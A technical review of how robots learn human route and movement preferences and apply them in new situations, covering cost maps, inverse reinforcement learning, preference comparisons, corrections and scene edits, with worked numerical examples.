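# Generalising Learned Human Preferences to New Situations in Robot Planning

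## What the robot must learn, and what counts as a new situation

In robotics, preference-aligned planning means getting a robot to its goal by a route or movement that people would want it to take, which requires more than avoiding collisions. A planner that works from geometry alone treats all free space as equal, so a lawn, a flower bed and a pavement, if equally flat and open, differ only in how long they take to cross. *Visual Representation Learning for Preference-Aware Path Planning* (Sikand, Rabiee and colleagues, 2021) gives two kinds of reason to prefer one surface to another: safety (dirt is better than mud) and the wishes of whoever deploys the robot (a dirt path is better than a flower bed). Few people could write such preferences down as numbers, so researchers have robots learn them from routes that someone drives, from rankings of surfaces, or from corrections to a movement.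 Applying these preferences is harder outside the places where the robot learned them, because it must choose a route or movement despite meeting ground, objects and lighting that nobody showed it.

### The planning objective

Take a delivery robot that has to carry a parcel across a university campus. Karnan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Wait, That Feels Familiar*, who ran a legged robot on just such a campus, express the problem as minimising a sum of two costs:

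J = J_goal + J_preference

Both terms depend on the trajectory, the sequence of positions that the robot plans to pass through. J_goal grows with the distance between the end of the trajectory and the goal. J_preference is the sum of the costs of the positions, where the cost of a position is a number for how undesirable the ground there is. Many papers instead use reward, which is cost with the sign reversed.

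The robot stores the ground costs in a cost map, an overhead grid of its surroundings with one cost per cell. To fill the map, Sikand and colleagues warped the camera image into an overhead view, cut it into patches covering about 0.3 square metres each, and used a small neural network to assign each patch a cost. The map kept the costs of ground that had passed out of view, which helped on sharp turns.

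Once the planner has the map, it searches for the lowest-cost route. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes the standard methods for searching a grid. Dijkstra's algorithm works outward from the start, always extending the lowest-cost partial route found so far and updating a cell's total whenever it finds a lower-cost way to reach it. A* adds an estimate of the remaining cost to each partial route's total, which steers the search towards the goal. It still returns the lowest-cost route, provided the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost.

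A moving robot often searches a much smaller set of options. In *CREStE*, a system for crossing cities without a detailed map, Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025) generate 31 arcs in front of the robot and sum the learned costs at sample points along each. They add a term for the distance from the arc's end to the next waypoint, then choose the arc with the lowest total. They had to tune the weight of this goal term by hand, and set it to a tenth of the learned cost's weight.

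Lawns and flower beds affect the search only through the costs, which the learner must supply. If the costs are wrong, even a perfect search will find the best route for the wrong preferences.

Suppose the campus robot has three ways to the same door. J_goal is then equal for all of them, and the ground decides.

| Route | Length | Cost per metre | Total | Total with grass at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
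| Pavement | 60 m | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Grass | 40 m | 2 | 80 | 56 |
| Flower bed | 30 m | 5 | 150 | 150 |

The robot keeps to the pavement when grass costs 2 per metre, but crosses the lawn when grass costs 1.4. The order of preference (pavement, then grass, then flowers) is the same in both cases. The route changes at 1.5, where 40 m of grass costs as much as 60 m of pavement. A learner can therefore recover the right order and still send the robot along the wrong route.

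This matters in practice because people often supply only an order. Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation*, note that an ordering shows which of two regions is easier but "not by how much". Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025), in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, address this by having the user attach a strength between 0 and 1 to each comparison. They found that their earlier system, PACER, which took only the order, often rated a route as poor when it took a worthwhile shortcut across mildly disliked ground.

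Even the differences between the costs do not determine which route is best. Adding 2 to all three costs in the table's third column keeps every difference between surfaces the same, but the totals become 180, 160 and 210. The grass route then has the lowest total, because the extra cost applies to every metre and the pavement route is longer. A person's comparison of two patches of ground gives no information about the cost of travelling a metre regardless of surface. Multiplying all the costs by the same factor does not change the ranking of these routes, though it would change the weight of the surface costs relative to J_goal among trajectories that end in different places.

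### Copying actions or learning a cost

A robot could copy what people do without using a cost function. Behaviour cloning trains a network on demonstrations, which are trajectories that a person drives, guides or walks. The network learns to map each situation directly to the action the person took in it. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of an expert who drives across a city as fast as possible. A cloned driver learns to turn right at a particular junction, but doesn't learn what to do at a junction the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the cost function that best explains the observed behaviour, might instead find that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, a preference that also applies to streets the expert never saw.

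Errors also compound in cloning. A small error takes the robot slightly off the expert's path, into positions with few demonstrations, where it makes larger errors.

If someone closes the campus pavement for repairs, a robot that copies a left turn will head into the barrier. A learned cost separates what the person minds from where things are, so a planner that uses one can recalculate the total cost of each remaining route.

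Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, measured the effect in simulated indoor scenes. An agent trained to imitate shortest paths between 2,000 start–goal pairs in each of four scenes succeeded on about 96% of those pairs and did worse on new pairs and in new scenes. An agent trained by trial and error on a given reward reached 96.75% success on new pairs in the familiar scenes. With twice as many demonstrations, the imitating agent almost matched it on a score that accounts for path length, but still reached the goal markedly less often. The reward was mostly progress towards the goal, computed from a true map. The result is good evidence that imitation transfers badly, but weaker evidence that a reward learned from people would have transferred well.

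Zhang and colleagues tested a case closer to this one, a real robot with a learned cost. They compared their system, CREStE, with ViNT, a navigation network trained by imitation, after fine-tuning ViNT on the same three hours of driving. In three places absent from the training data, operators had to step in an average of 12.2 times per 100 m with ViNT and 1.5 times with CREStE. The experiment also included a stripped-down CREStE that learned a cost from the demonstrations, but without people's judgements of which alternative routes were unwanted and without the network stage that organises the overhead map. It needed 10.5 interventions per 100 m, only slightly fewer than ViNT. Each method had only two runs per place, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that most of the gain came from those judgements and that network stage, and rather little from learning a cost in itself.

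A more basic reason a learned cost can fail to transfer is that many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well but lead to different behaviour elsewhere, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) stress in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. In the three-route example, someone takes 60 m of pavement rather than 40 m of grass. If pavement costs 1 per metre, any grass cost above 1.5 per metre explains that choice, so the demonstration supports grass costs of 2 and 5 equally well. On another campus, the options are 60 m of pavement or 25 m of grass. The pavement route costs 60. At 2 per metre, the grass route costs 50 and the robot crosses the lawn. At 5 per metre, it costs 125 and the robot stays on the pavement.

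*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty for cars that learn on a closed test track and then drive in a city. It separates the error caused by limited data about the new setting from the error already present in the reward, which more varied demonstrations help reduce. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) build on earlier proofs that a reward can transfer if experts demonstrate under sufficiently different dynamics (the rules for how actions change the situation). To limit the number of demonstrations needed, their method chooses which dynamics to ask about next.

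*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), which uses robot arms and household objects, describes two further failures. First, when a person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop because liquids should stay away from electronics, the robot may learn to avoid laptops instead. The laptop is then a spurious cue, something that coincides with the person's choices in training but is not the reason for them. Second, a reward that is correct for everything in the training scenes can still return an arbitrary value for an object that never appeared in them.

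### Five kinds of new situation

A distribution shift is any difference between the situations a model learned from and those it has to work in. The term covers changes that need quite different remedies.

The mildest change is a new layout, such as the same surfaces in the same light arranged differently, or a familiar campus with a new start and goal. If the costs are right, they still apply, and the planner only has to find a new route. But a new layout can reveal that a cost was only loosely constrained, as the 25 m lawn did.

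The same ground can also look different under different lighting. Karnan and colleagues trained one comparison model on daytime data for every surface in their tests and supplied the operator's preferences for all of them. By day, its routes stayed close to those of a human driver. After dark, the largest gap between its route and the human's grew about sixfold at one of the same two sites and nearly ninefold at the other. The ground and the preferences were unchanged, but the model no longer recognised the surfaces, a failure that tree shadows can also cause at noon.

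A new kind of ground or object is harder because there may be no correct cost to retrieve. In the same study, the operator ranked concrete above grass and grass above marble rocks. The robot then encountered pebble pavement, and it could not tell from the ranking whether to assign the pavement a cost like that of concrete or that of rocks. A robot arm that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class faces the same problem with a lump of modelling clay.

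Even when everything in view is familiar, the robot's cost can be wrong because the context or the trade-off has changed. After a week of rain, the cost of the campus lawn may need to rise from 2 to 4. Mao and colleagues mention a delivery robot that turns out to struggle in tall grass, so its operator wants it to move towards short grass or pavement. Schwaiger and colleagues conclude that cost depends on terrain, platform and mission together, and that no single label can be correct for every robot or task. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) addresses the case where context changes how much a feature counts. A feature is any measured property on which the cost may depend, such as metres driven on grass. With household objects, the task itself can be the context. Amin and colleagues note that modelling clay belongs in the bag when the aim is to pack art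 supplies, but not when it is to set aside painting supplies.

The last kind of new situation is a new person. A groundskeeper and a courier can want different routes across the same lawn, and watching the courier drive more will not reveal the groundskeeper's preferences. The robot must either get some evidence from the new person or guess from other people's preferences. Mao and colleagues use evidence from the new person, which their network takes as a few comparisons when it runs, with no retraining. They tested it under three preference orderings of the same terrain, which can stand in for three operators, though they chose the orderings themselves.

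Real outings combine these kinds of change. One of the campus sites used by Karnan and colleagues had both bushes, which were new to the robot, and tree shadows, so a failure there does not by itself show which of the two caused it. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) handles combinations by classing each change to a base task as visual, semantic, behavioural or some mix of these; a new robot arm, for instance, is both visual and behavioural. That suits policies that turn images and instructions directly into actions. For a robot that plans with learned costs, it helps more to ask whether recognition has failed, a cost is out of date, or a different person's preferences now apply. These problems need different fixes, since better vision may correct the night-time failure but will not tell the robot what the groundskeeper wants.

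### Measures of success

Five measures recur in experiments on these problems.

- Hausdorff distance to a reference route: the farthest that any point on either route lies from the nearest point on the other.
- Share of the route on preferred ground: the percentage of the distance travelled that agrees with the operator's preferences.
- Interventions per 100 m: how many times an operator has to take over for every 100 m driven.
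- Regret: the extra cost, by the person's true preferences, of the chosen plan over the best available plan.
- Pairwise win rate: the share of pairs of trajectories in which the learned reward picks the one the person prefers, with a tie counting as half.

Regret is the measure most directly tied to the planning objective. If the true cost of grass is 2 per metre and the robot has learned 1.4, it crosses the lawn at a true cost of 80 when the pavement would have cost 60, a regret of 20. If the true cost is 1.4 and the robot has learned 2, it takes the pavement at 60 when the lawn would have cost 56, a regret of 4. If the true cost is 2 and the robot has learned 1.6, it still takes the pavement, so the error causes no regret in this layout, though it could in another.

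## Choosing what evidence of preference to collect

Someone who guides a robot arm carrying coffee round a laptop shows the robot one acceptable movement, but not whether the arm should also go round a phone. Researchers can narrow this down by collecting more demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, rankings of several, physical corrections, edits to the scene, or trajectories that people label as bad. These kinds of evidence take different amounts of effort to collect. They also rule out different explanations of the person's behaviour, which affects what the robot does in new situations.

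### From a choice to a probability

People do not always pick the option they prefer, so most methods treat an answer as a noisy choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person picks trajectory A over trajectory B is

P(A over B) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

where R is a trajectory's total reward. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the better option almost every time. In the campus example, the pavement route cost 60 and the grass route 80. With β = 0.1, the person picks the pavement with probability 0.88. With β = 0.02, the probability is only 0.60.

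Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, used a version of the formula that covers any number of options:

P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have chosen. In a comparison, these options are the two trajectories on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have driven, and in a physical correction, all the ways they could have pushed the arm. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world containing a rug and a goal. If both routes in a comparison reach the goal and the person picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the same route also shows that the person wants to reach the goal, because many of the other routes they could have taken never get there.

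The drawback is that demonstrations don't come with a list of the options the person had, so the robot has to assume one. If a driver kept to the pavement because a fence blocked the lawn, a robot that counts the lawn as an option will wrongly infer that the driver dislikes grass. Near-duplicate options can also lead to wrong inferences, even when the list is right. *LESS is More* (2020) describes a choice between two equally good routes, one left and one right, and the formula gives each a probability of 0.5. If the right-hand side offers three almost identical routes instead of one, the predicted probability of going left drops to 0.25, though the person faces much the same decision. A robot that then sees the person go left will overestimate how strongly they prefer that route.

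### What the detour leaves open

Suppose the robot considers two explanations for the coffee detour: the person wants it to avoid laptops, or wants it to keep liquids away from electronics. Both predict the detour equally well, so if the odds were 50:50 before the demonstration, they are still 50:50 after it and would remain so after ten more detours round laptops.

A phone can separate the two readings. The robot shows the person two equally long movements of a full cup, one over a phone and one round it. Someone who wants liquids kept away from electronics picks the detour with probability 0.9, say. Someone who minds only laptops has no reason to prefer either, so their probability is 0.5. If the person picks the detour, Bayes' rule weights each reading by how well it predicted the answer, and the probability of the electronics reading becomes

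0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

A second such answer raises it to 0.76. This calculation treats the two answers as independent. That is doubtful if the robot repeats its question, so the second comparison should use a different phone or table. If the person's first answer had gone the other way, the probability would have dropped to 0.17.

The person chose the detour twice, but the cup was full each time, so the robot cannot tell whether the liquid matters. Someone who wants everything kept away from electronics would have given the same answers. To find out, the robot has to ask about an empty cup. In general, it learns from a question only if the possible preferences that fit the earlier answers predict different answers to the new one, and it can test only preferences that its features can express.

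### When the robot misjudges how reliable people are

The 0.9 in this example depends on an assumed β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studied wrong assumptions about β, mainly in simulated grid worlds, and found that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward fits their answers as well as any other reward does, whatever β the robot assumes. But if they make a mistake, its probability under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, and the robot becomes confident in a reward that fits the mistake.

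In the phone example, doubling β raises the 0.9 to 0.988. An answer for the detour then raises the probability of the electronics reading to 0.66 instead of 0.64, which hardly matters. But if a person who does care about electronics answers wrongly once, the probability falls to 0.02 instead of 0.17, and the robot needs six correct answers instead of three to bring it back above a half.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by telling people which reward to act on and measuring how closely they followed it. In a small study, seven people gave demonstrations by steering through a deliberately slippery grid world, and also answered comparisons. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. In simulation, fitting β helped with short-sighted people but not with overoptimistic ones, whose behaviour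 the formula sometimes could not match at any value of β.

In these results, demonstrations gave the most information when people were highly rational, but comparisons gave more when people were noisy, even with the same β for both types of feedback. A careless demonstrator can produce any of a huge number of uninformative trajectories, whereas a comparison limits the person to two that the robot chose because they were informative.

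Using one β per person is still crude. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary with the expected reliability of each answer when training language models on human comparisons. In robotics, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) lets β vary between features, because people can attend to only a limited amount at once.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and rankings

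Someone guiding a mug past a laptop may pay little attention to how close it comes to a bystander. A robot that treats every part of the demonstration as intentional could conclude that the bystander doesn't matter. Merker and colleagues first look for features that the demonstrations handled inconsistently. They discard what the robot learned about those features, keep what it learned about the rest, and then choose comparisons that should show how much the inconsistent features matter. The robot also tells the person which feature to concentrate on.

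In simulation, without the spoken hint, this approach scored 13.0% higher after five questions than a standard method of choosing comparisons, and 30.8% higher in the most favourable case. In a study with 12 people, both the wiping and the hint improved the learned reward, though the researchers had given the robot a correct list of the neglected features. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the hint's benefit in simulation peaked after a few questions and then shrank, because answers about one feature don't show how to weigh it against the others.

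Comparisons are physically much easier for people than demonstrations. On a standard workload questionnaire, Merker and colleagues found an average physical demand of 3.8 for comparisons, against 31.7 for guiding the arm by hand in an earlier study with different participants. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, but this difference was not significant with 12 people in each group. Comparisons may require as much thought as demonstrations. They also let people judge movements that would be unsafe on a real arm, since these can be shown in simulation.

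A ranking provides several comparisons in one task. For example, ranking four trajectories gives six pairwise comparisons. But the person has to keep more options in mind than when comparing two, and the ranking doesn't show how much they prefer one trajectory to another or where a trajectory not on the list would fall.

Comparisons of whole routes can partly show how strongly a person prefers one surface to another. If a person prefers 60 m of pavement to 40 m of grass, but 40 m of grass to 70 m of pavement, then the penalty for a metre of grass should be between 1.5 and 1.75 times the penalty for a metre of pavement.

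The robot still has to find trajectories worth comparing. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this by varying both the preferences the robot imagines and the environment. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the weights the person might give each feature. It samples sets of weights from this distribution, selects some that differ widely, and plans the best trajectory under each. It then finds the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. An outer search repeats this process in imagined environments, moving objects around a table or changing a road's surface, and the robot shows the person the most informative pair found.

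With ten simulated users, the correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.998 in a lunar-landing game, 0.979 on a tabletop and 0.906 for delivery routes. The delivery task needed about 16 questions, the most of the three. Then 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The median correlations were:

| Task | CRED | Random trajectories in random environments | Trajectories from the current best guess, one environment |
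|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee across a table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivery route | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

CRED did better than random trajectories on the tabletop task, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, people found its questions easier to answer and less tiring, which matters because random trajectories can be informative in theory but confusing to look at.

The tabletop score is weaker evidence about unfamiliar objects than it appears. Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the arm away from electronics, and "electronics" was already one of the robot's features, so the robot didn't have to learn that a laptop and a phone belong together. The correlation also measures how well two rewards agree over many possible trajectories, not the regret of the trajectory the robot would choose. Searching over environments as well as trajectories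 also takes a lot of computation.

### Corrections to a route or movement

A person giving a correction changes only the part of the robot's behaviour they dislike. This takes less work than a full demonstration, but someone has to watch the robot.

*Learning User Preferences from Corrections on State Lattices* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) is an early example for routes. It used a campus map of 2,752 cells, each with its own cost. The planner proposed a route, a simulated user redrew it, and each correction became an inequality requiring the new route to cost less than the old one. Many cost maps satisfy such inequalities, so Wilde and colleagues chose one in which neighbouring cells had similar costs and few costs were far from a neutral value.

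After 20 corrections, the median error on routes between new starts and goals was 0.07, meaning that the learned routes cost about 7% more than the best ones. A naive rule, which doubled the cost of cells the user had avoided and halved the cost of cells they had chosen, had an error of 0.41. Giving neighbouring cells similar costs sped up learning on the training routes, but its effect on new routes was inconclusive. Too much smoothing made results worse on both because the robot overestimated how far each disliked area extended. Because the terrain costs were tied to places on one map, they could carry over to new routes across that campus but not to another campus.

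In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 876 corrections that 120 participants made to a robot arm picking up and placing objects. They turned each correction into two kinds of comparison, one ranking the corrected movement above what the robot had been about to do, and the other ranking each moment of the robot's behaviour before the correction below the moment that preceded it. The corrected movements helped most in inferring where the person wanted the object to go, while the lead-up helped most in predicting when someone would step in. Comparing neighbouring moments gave better results than ordering the whole lead-up, which suggests that a correction is mainly evidence about what happened just before it.

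Accuracy barely changed for people whose corrections were not in the training data. This is encouraging for new users, but it mostly shows that different people correct a robot in similar ways. The study tested goal inference and timing. It did not test whether people with conflicting tastes would each get the behaviour they wanted, or whether a robot using the learned values would need fewer corrections.

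### Edits to the scene

When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table's edge, takes a longer path and changes posture, and any of these changes could be the reason for the correction. A spoken correction can remove this ambiguity by naming the laptop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose another solution, a system called FERRET that replays the robot's movement while the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the movement becomes acceptable. Since the robot's motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain the edit. Edits can also express preferences that no arm movement can, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop when both are on the table.

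Ngui and colleagues found that with a laptop alone, every network they tried could learn the right cost from ordinary movements of the arm. With a cup beside the laptop, every network failed and gave high costs to the area where both objects had stood. When the edits moved the laptop and left the cup in place, one network came close to the true cost. Its input described each object's position relative to the robot's gripper, so moving the object and moving the arm had similar effects on its input. Two other networks, which had to learn the relations between objects, gave high costs to too wide an area.

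In the third case, the arm had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers moved the arm but kept the scene fixed, and added an equal number of examples with a closed cup to show that all positions were then equally good. The two networks that had marked too wide an area now did best, with almost no error for the closed cup. An earlier method, FERL, learned the same cost for both cups because its input did not include whether the cup was open.

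An edit identifies the object that matters, but not necessarily which of its properties matters. After someone moves the laptop, it is still equally likely that the preference is about laptops or about electronics in general. Swapping the laptop for a phone could distinguish the two. We also don't know how much effort edits would take ordinary users, because the researchers made all the examples themselves.

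### Trajectories labelled as bad

Most demonstrations show good behaviour, so a reward learned from them alone may be unreliable when the robot behaves badly. For CREStE, people labelled unwanted counterfactual trajectories, which are alternative routes through the same scene that the robot did not take.

For *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) collected judgements of this kind on a much larger scale. They took 187,920 scenes from recordings of robots driving among people and drew four trajectories on each camera image. One was the route the robot had taken, two were copies turned to the left and right, and the last was a longer or shorter alternative, usually towards the side an annotator favoured. Comparing all six pairs in every scene gave 1,127,520 comparisons. Two of the eight annotators judged each scene, and they agreed 79.3% of the time. A reward network trained with the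 Bradley–Terry formula picked the preferred trajectory in 83.01% of comparisons from unseen recordings.

The researchers used the comparisons to adapt three pretrained navigation policies, GNM, ViNT and OmniVLA. They trained one version of each to imitate the trajectory that won the most comparisons, and another to score well on the reward network while staying close to the original policy. Compared with policies fine-tuned on the routes actually driven, near-collisions in unseen recordings fell by an average of 49.7% with imitation and 53.1% with the reward. On a four-legged robot among pedestrians, pillars and desks, average success rose from 20% to 49% with imitation and 56% with the reward. Both versions clearly beat fine-tuning on the driven routes, but the gap between them is uncertain because each combination of policy, training method and setting had only five trials.

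Annotators could also answer that both trajectories were bad. Seneviratne and colleagues left those answers out because a Bradley–Terry comparison needs a winner. A robot trained this way can learn that one route is better than another without learning that neither is acceptable. This is a weakness in an unfamiliar place where every option may be poor.

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compares four ways to collect examples of bad behaviour for robot arms, using five tabletop tasks that include pouring and stacking cups. The most laborious is for an operator to guide the arm through a failure by hand, reset the objects and replay the motion for the camera. Letting an existing policy fail takes roughly half the effort, but nobody controls which failures result. Filming a person who fails on purpose needs no robot. A simulated copy of the scene takes work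 to build, but only once, and a program then generates and grades failures automatically. With the other three methods, people grade each attempt by how much of the task it completed.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used each source to adapt a pretrained network that scores progress in robot videos. A robot then practised three of the tasks by trial and error, guided by those scores and a human signal of success. It succeeded in 40% of trials on average with the unadapted network and 60% to 73.3% with the adapted versions. Hand-guided failures gave the highest average, but their lead was small for the extra work they required. On one task, practice with the unadapted network lowered the robot's success rate from 45% to 5% because the network gave credit for cups that were already stacked at the start.

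Adding more failures sometimes hurt. On recorded tests, ten policy failures per task worked as well as five hand-guided ones, but with twenty the network did worse than with no adaptation. Simulated failures also became harmful by 25 per task. Larger sets meant longer training, so either the data or the training time could be the cause. Scores on the recorded tests predicted success on the robot only weakly, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.24, neither significant across 15 pairs of reward and task. The scores were enough to identify a badly broken reward, but not to rank the decent ones reliably.

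These were failures to do the task, and people mostly agree on what counts as failure. A video of someone spilling coffee is useful for teaching a robot not to spill, but it doesn't show which of two successful routes a person prefers.

### Matching the evidence to the new situation

When familiar terrain appears in a new layout, the robot mainly needs its terrain costs to be on the right scale. People can provide this information by comparing whole routes of different lengths or by correcting routes the robot has planned, since they make corrections where its costs produced a bad route. Demonstrations are a sensible start if people can drive the robot well, but they should include places where staying on the preferred surface requires a long detour.

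If familiar ground only looks different, the robot needs images of it in the new light, not more answers about preference.

Learning preferences about a new kind of ground or object requires evidence that includes it. Imagined scenes make this evidence easy to collect, because a phone can replace the laptop on a screen and nobody has to carry coffee over either one. Scene edits are most useful when several objects are close together and moving the arm would change its distance to all of them. The robot may have to ask for help during operation when it encounters something nobody thought to include.

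When the context changes, it is usually most useful to ask the person the same question in both contexts. For example, the robot could ask about the same movement with the cup open and then closed, or about crossing the same lawn when it is dry and then wet. If the person's answer changes, the context is the likely reason. To learn how far a trade-off has shifted, the robot needs comparisons between routes close to the point where the person would switch from one to the other, or comparisons in which the person says how strongly they prefer one option.

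A new user can start by answering a few comparisons, which require no driving skill and little physical effort. The robot should use these to ask about choices on which earlier users disagreed. Labelled examples of collisions and spills are worth collecting once and reusing for everyone, but the robot should ask each person how much they mind it crossing a lawn.

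## Inferring costs from observed routes by inverse reinforcement learning

Taxis, phones and delivery robots record many routes without anyone having to answer questions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers costs from these routes. It starts with the routes, a model of where each action leads, and usually a list of features, then searches for costs that would make the observed routes sensible choices. A behavioural model defines which choices are sensible by making an assumption about how people's choices follow from their costs. Some methods assume that people always take the lowest-cost route, while others assume only that they tend to.

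### Why many costs fit the same route

If every surface has zero cost, all routes are equally good, so zero cost is consistent with any behaviour and useless for predicting it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the whole set of rewards that make a given policy (a rule that gives the action to take in each situation) optimal. This set is large, so they suggested, as a heuristic, choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives.

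Ruling out zero still leaves many candidates. In the three-route example, taking the pavement at a cost of 1 per metre is consistent with any grass cost above 1.5 and any flower-bed cost above 2.

Some of the ambiguity has nothing to do with the ground. Imagine that the door is inside a courtyard, and that the learner adds a reward of 10 to every step into the courtyard and a cost of 10 to every step out. Any route from outside enters once more than it leaves, so every total shifts by the same 10 and the ranking of routes stays the same. The general form of this change is called potential shaping:

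R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Φ can be any function of the state, and the discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. In the courtyard example, Φ is 10 inside and 0 outside, and γ is 1.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) counted how many reward values remain undetermined even when a noisy person's behaviour is fully known. With n states and k actions, a table of rewards has n × k entries, but the behaviour supplies only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, because the probabilities must add up to 1. On a map with 1,000 cells and four possible moves, that gives 3,000 independent probabilities from which to infer 4,000 rewards, however long anyone watches.

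### Feature matching and maximum-margin planning

Many methods reduce the number of unknowns by making cost a weighted sum of features:

C(ξ) = Σ w_k f_k(ξ)

where ξ is a route, f_k(ξ) is the total of feature k along it, and w_k is that feature's weight. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that a robot can do as well as the person without finding the right weights. If its routes have the same average feature totals as the person's, their average cost is the same too, whatever the weights are.

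Very different behaviour can produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match these totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip driving in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, required the demonstrated route to be cheaper than every alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between the routes:

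C(demonstrated) + L(ξ) ≤ C(ξ) + slack

The loss L(ξ) might be the number of cells on ξ that the teacher did not visit. Slack allows the method to violate the margin rule with a penalty, and among the weights that satisfy the rule, the method favours small ones. Assigning zero cost everywhere no longer satisfies the rule, because all routes then tie and leave no margin.

The result can still be arbitrary. If we measure the three routes in tens of metres and let L be the distance travelled off the pavement, L is 4 for the grass route and 3 for the flower bed route. With no slack and no negative costs, the smallest weights that satisfy the rule are 0 for pavement and 1 each for grass and flowers. These weights keep the robot on the pavement here, but they give pavement zero cost at any length and treat lawns and flower beds alike, and the demonstration supports neither conclusion.

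During training, the method subtracts the loss from the cost map, which makes bad alternatives look attractive, and the planner finds the lowest-cost route on the result. The weights then change to raise the cost of that route and lower the cost of the demonstrated one. Each round needs only an ordinary search such as A*. In one of Ratliff and colleagues' experiments, the learner trained on a single example path along a road in a satellite image and then followed roads in a separate area. When the example path went through trees instead, the learner kept to the trees. On laser data from a helicopter, the method planned better than a classifier that copied the teacher's next move. It also did better than costs learned from regions that a trainer had labelled by hand as low, medium or high cost, although those labels gave the learner more explicit information.

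Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that imperfect demonstrations cause problems. If no weights make someone's route the best one, none can make it the best by a margin.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues gave every route a probability instead of looking only for the cheapest. Many distributions over routes match the person's average features. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability most evenly and so adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the features. It has the form

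P(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−C(ξ′))

The sum runs over all routes ξ′ from the same start to the same goal. Routes with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. This is the earlier formula for choosing among many options, with the rationality parameter β included in the weights. Large weights can therefore mean either that people strongly dislike some surfaces or that they choose very consistently.

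Learning means finding the weights that make the demonstrated route ξ_D most probable. Its log-probability is

log P(ξ_D) = −Σ w_k f_k(ξ_D) − log Z

When we differentiate this with respect to w_k, the sum contributes −f_k(ξ_D). The −log Z term contributes the average of f_k over all routes, weighted by their current probabilities. The gradient is

∂ log P(ξ_D) / ∂w_k = E[f_k] − f_k(ξ_D)

The gradient is the expected feature total minus the demonstrated one. Each step raises the cost of features that the model predicts too often and lowers the cost of those it predicts too rarely. At the maximum the two totals match, so the method satisfies the feature-matching condition and also determines which distribution to use. When each action has only one possible outcome, learning cannot get stuck at a peak lower than the global maximum.

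A road network has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues calculated the expected features in two sweeps. The backward sweep starts at the goal and, for each junction, adds up exp(−cost) over all routes from there to the goal. These sums give the probability of each turn. The forward sweep starts at the origin and uses the turn probabilities to work out how often each road is used under the model. Multiplying these frequencies by the roads' features and summing over roads gives E[f_k].

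### One learning step on the three routes

With three routes, the calculation fits in a table. Each feature is the distance travelled on one surface, in tens of metres. All weights start at 1, the step size is 0.1, and the person takes the pavement.

| | Pavement | Grass | Flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of route (tens of metres) | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Probability of route at the start | 0.035 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
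| Expected feature total | 0.21 | 1.04 | 2.12 |
| Demonstrated feature total | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | −5.79 | 1.04 | 2.12 |
| New weight | 0.42 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| New probability of route | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

At first the model favours the route through the flower bed, only because it is the shortest. After one learning step, the pavement has the lowest cost.

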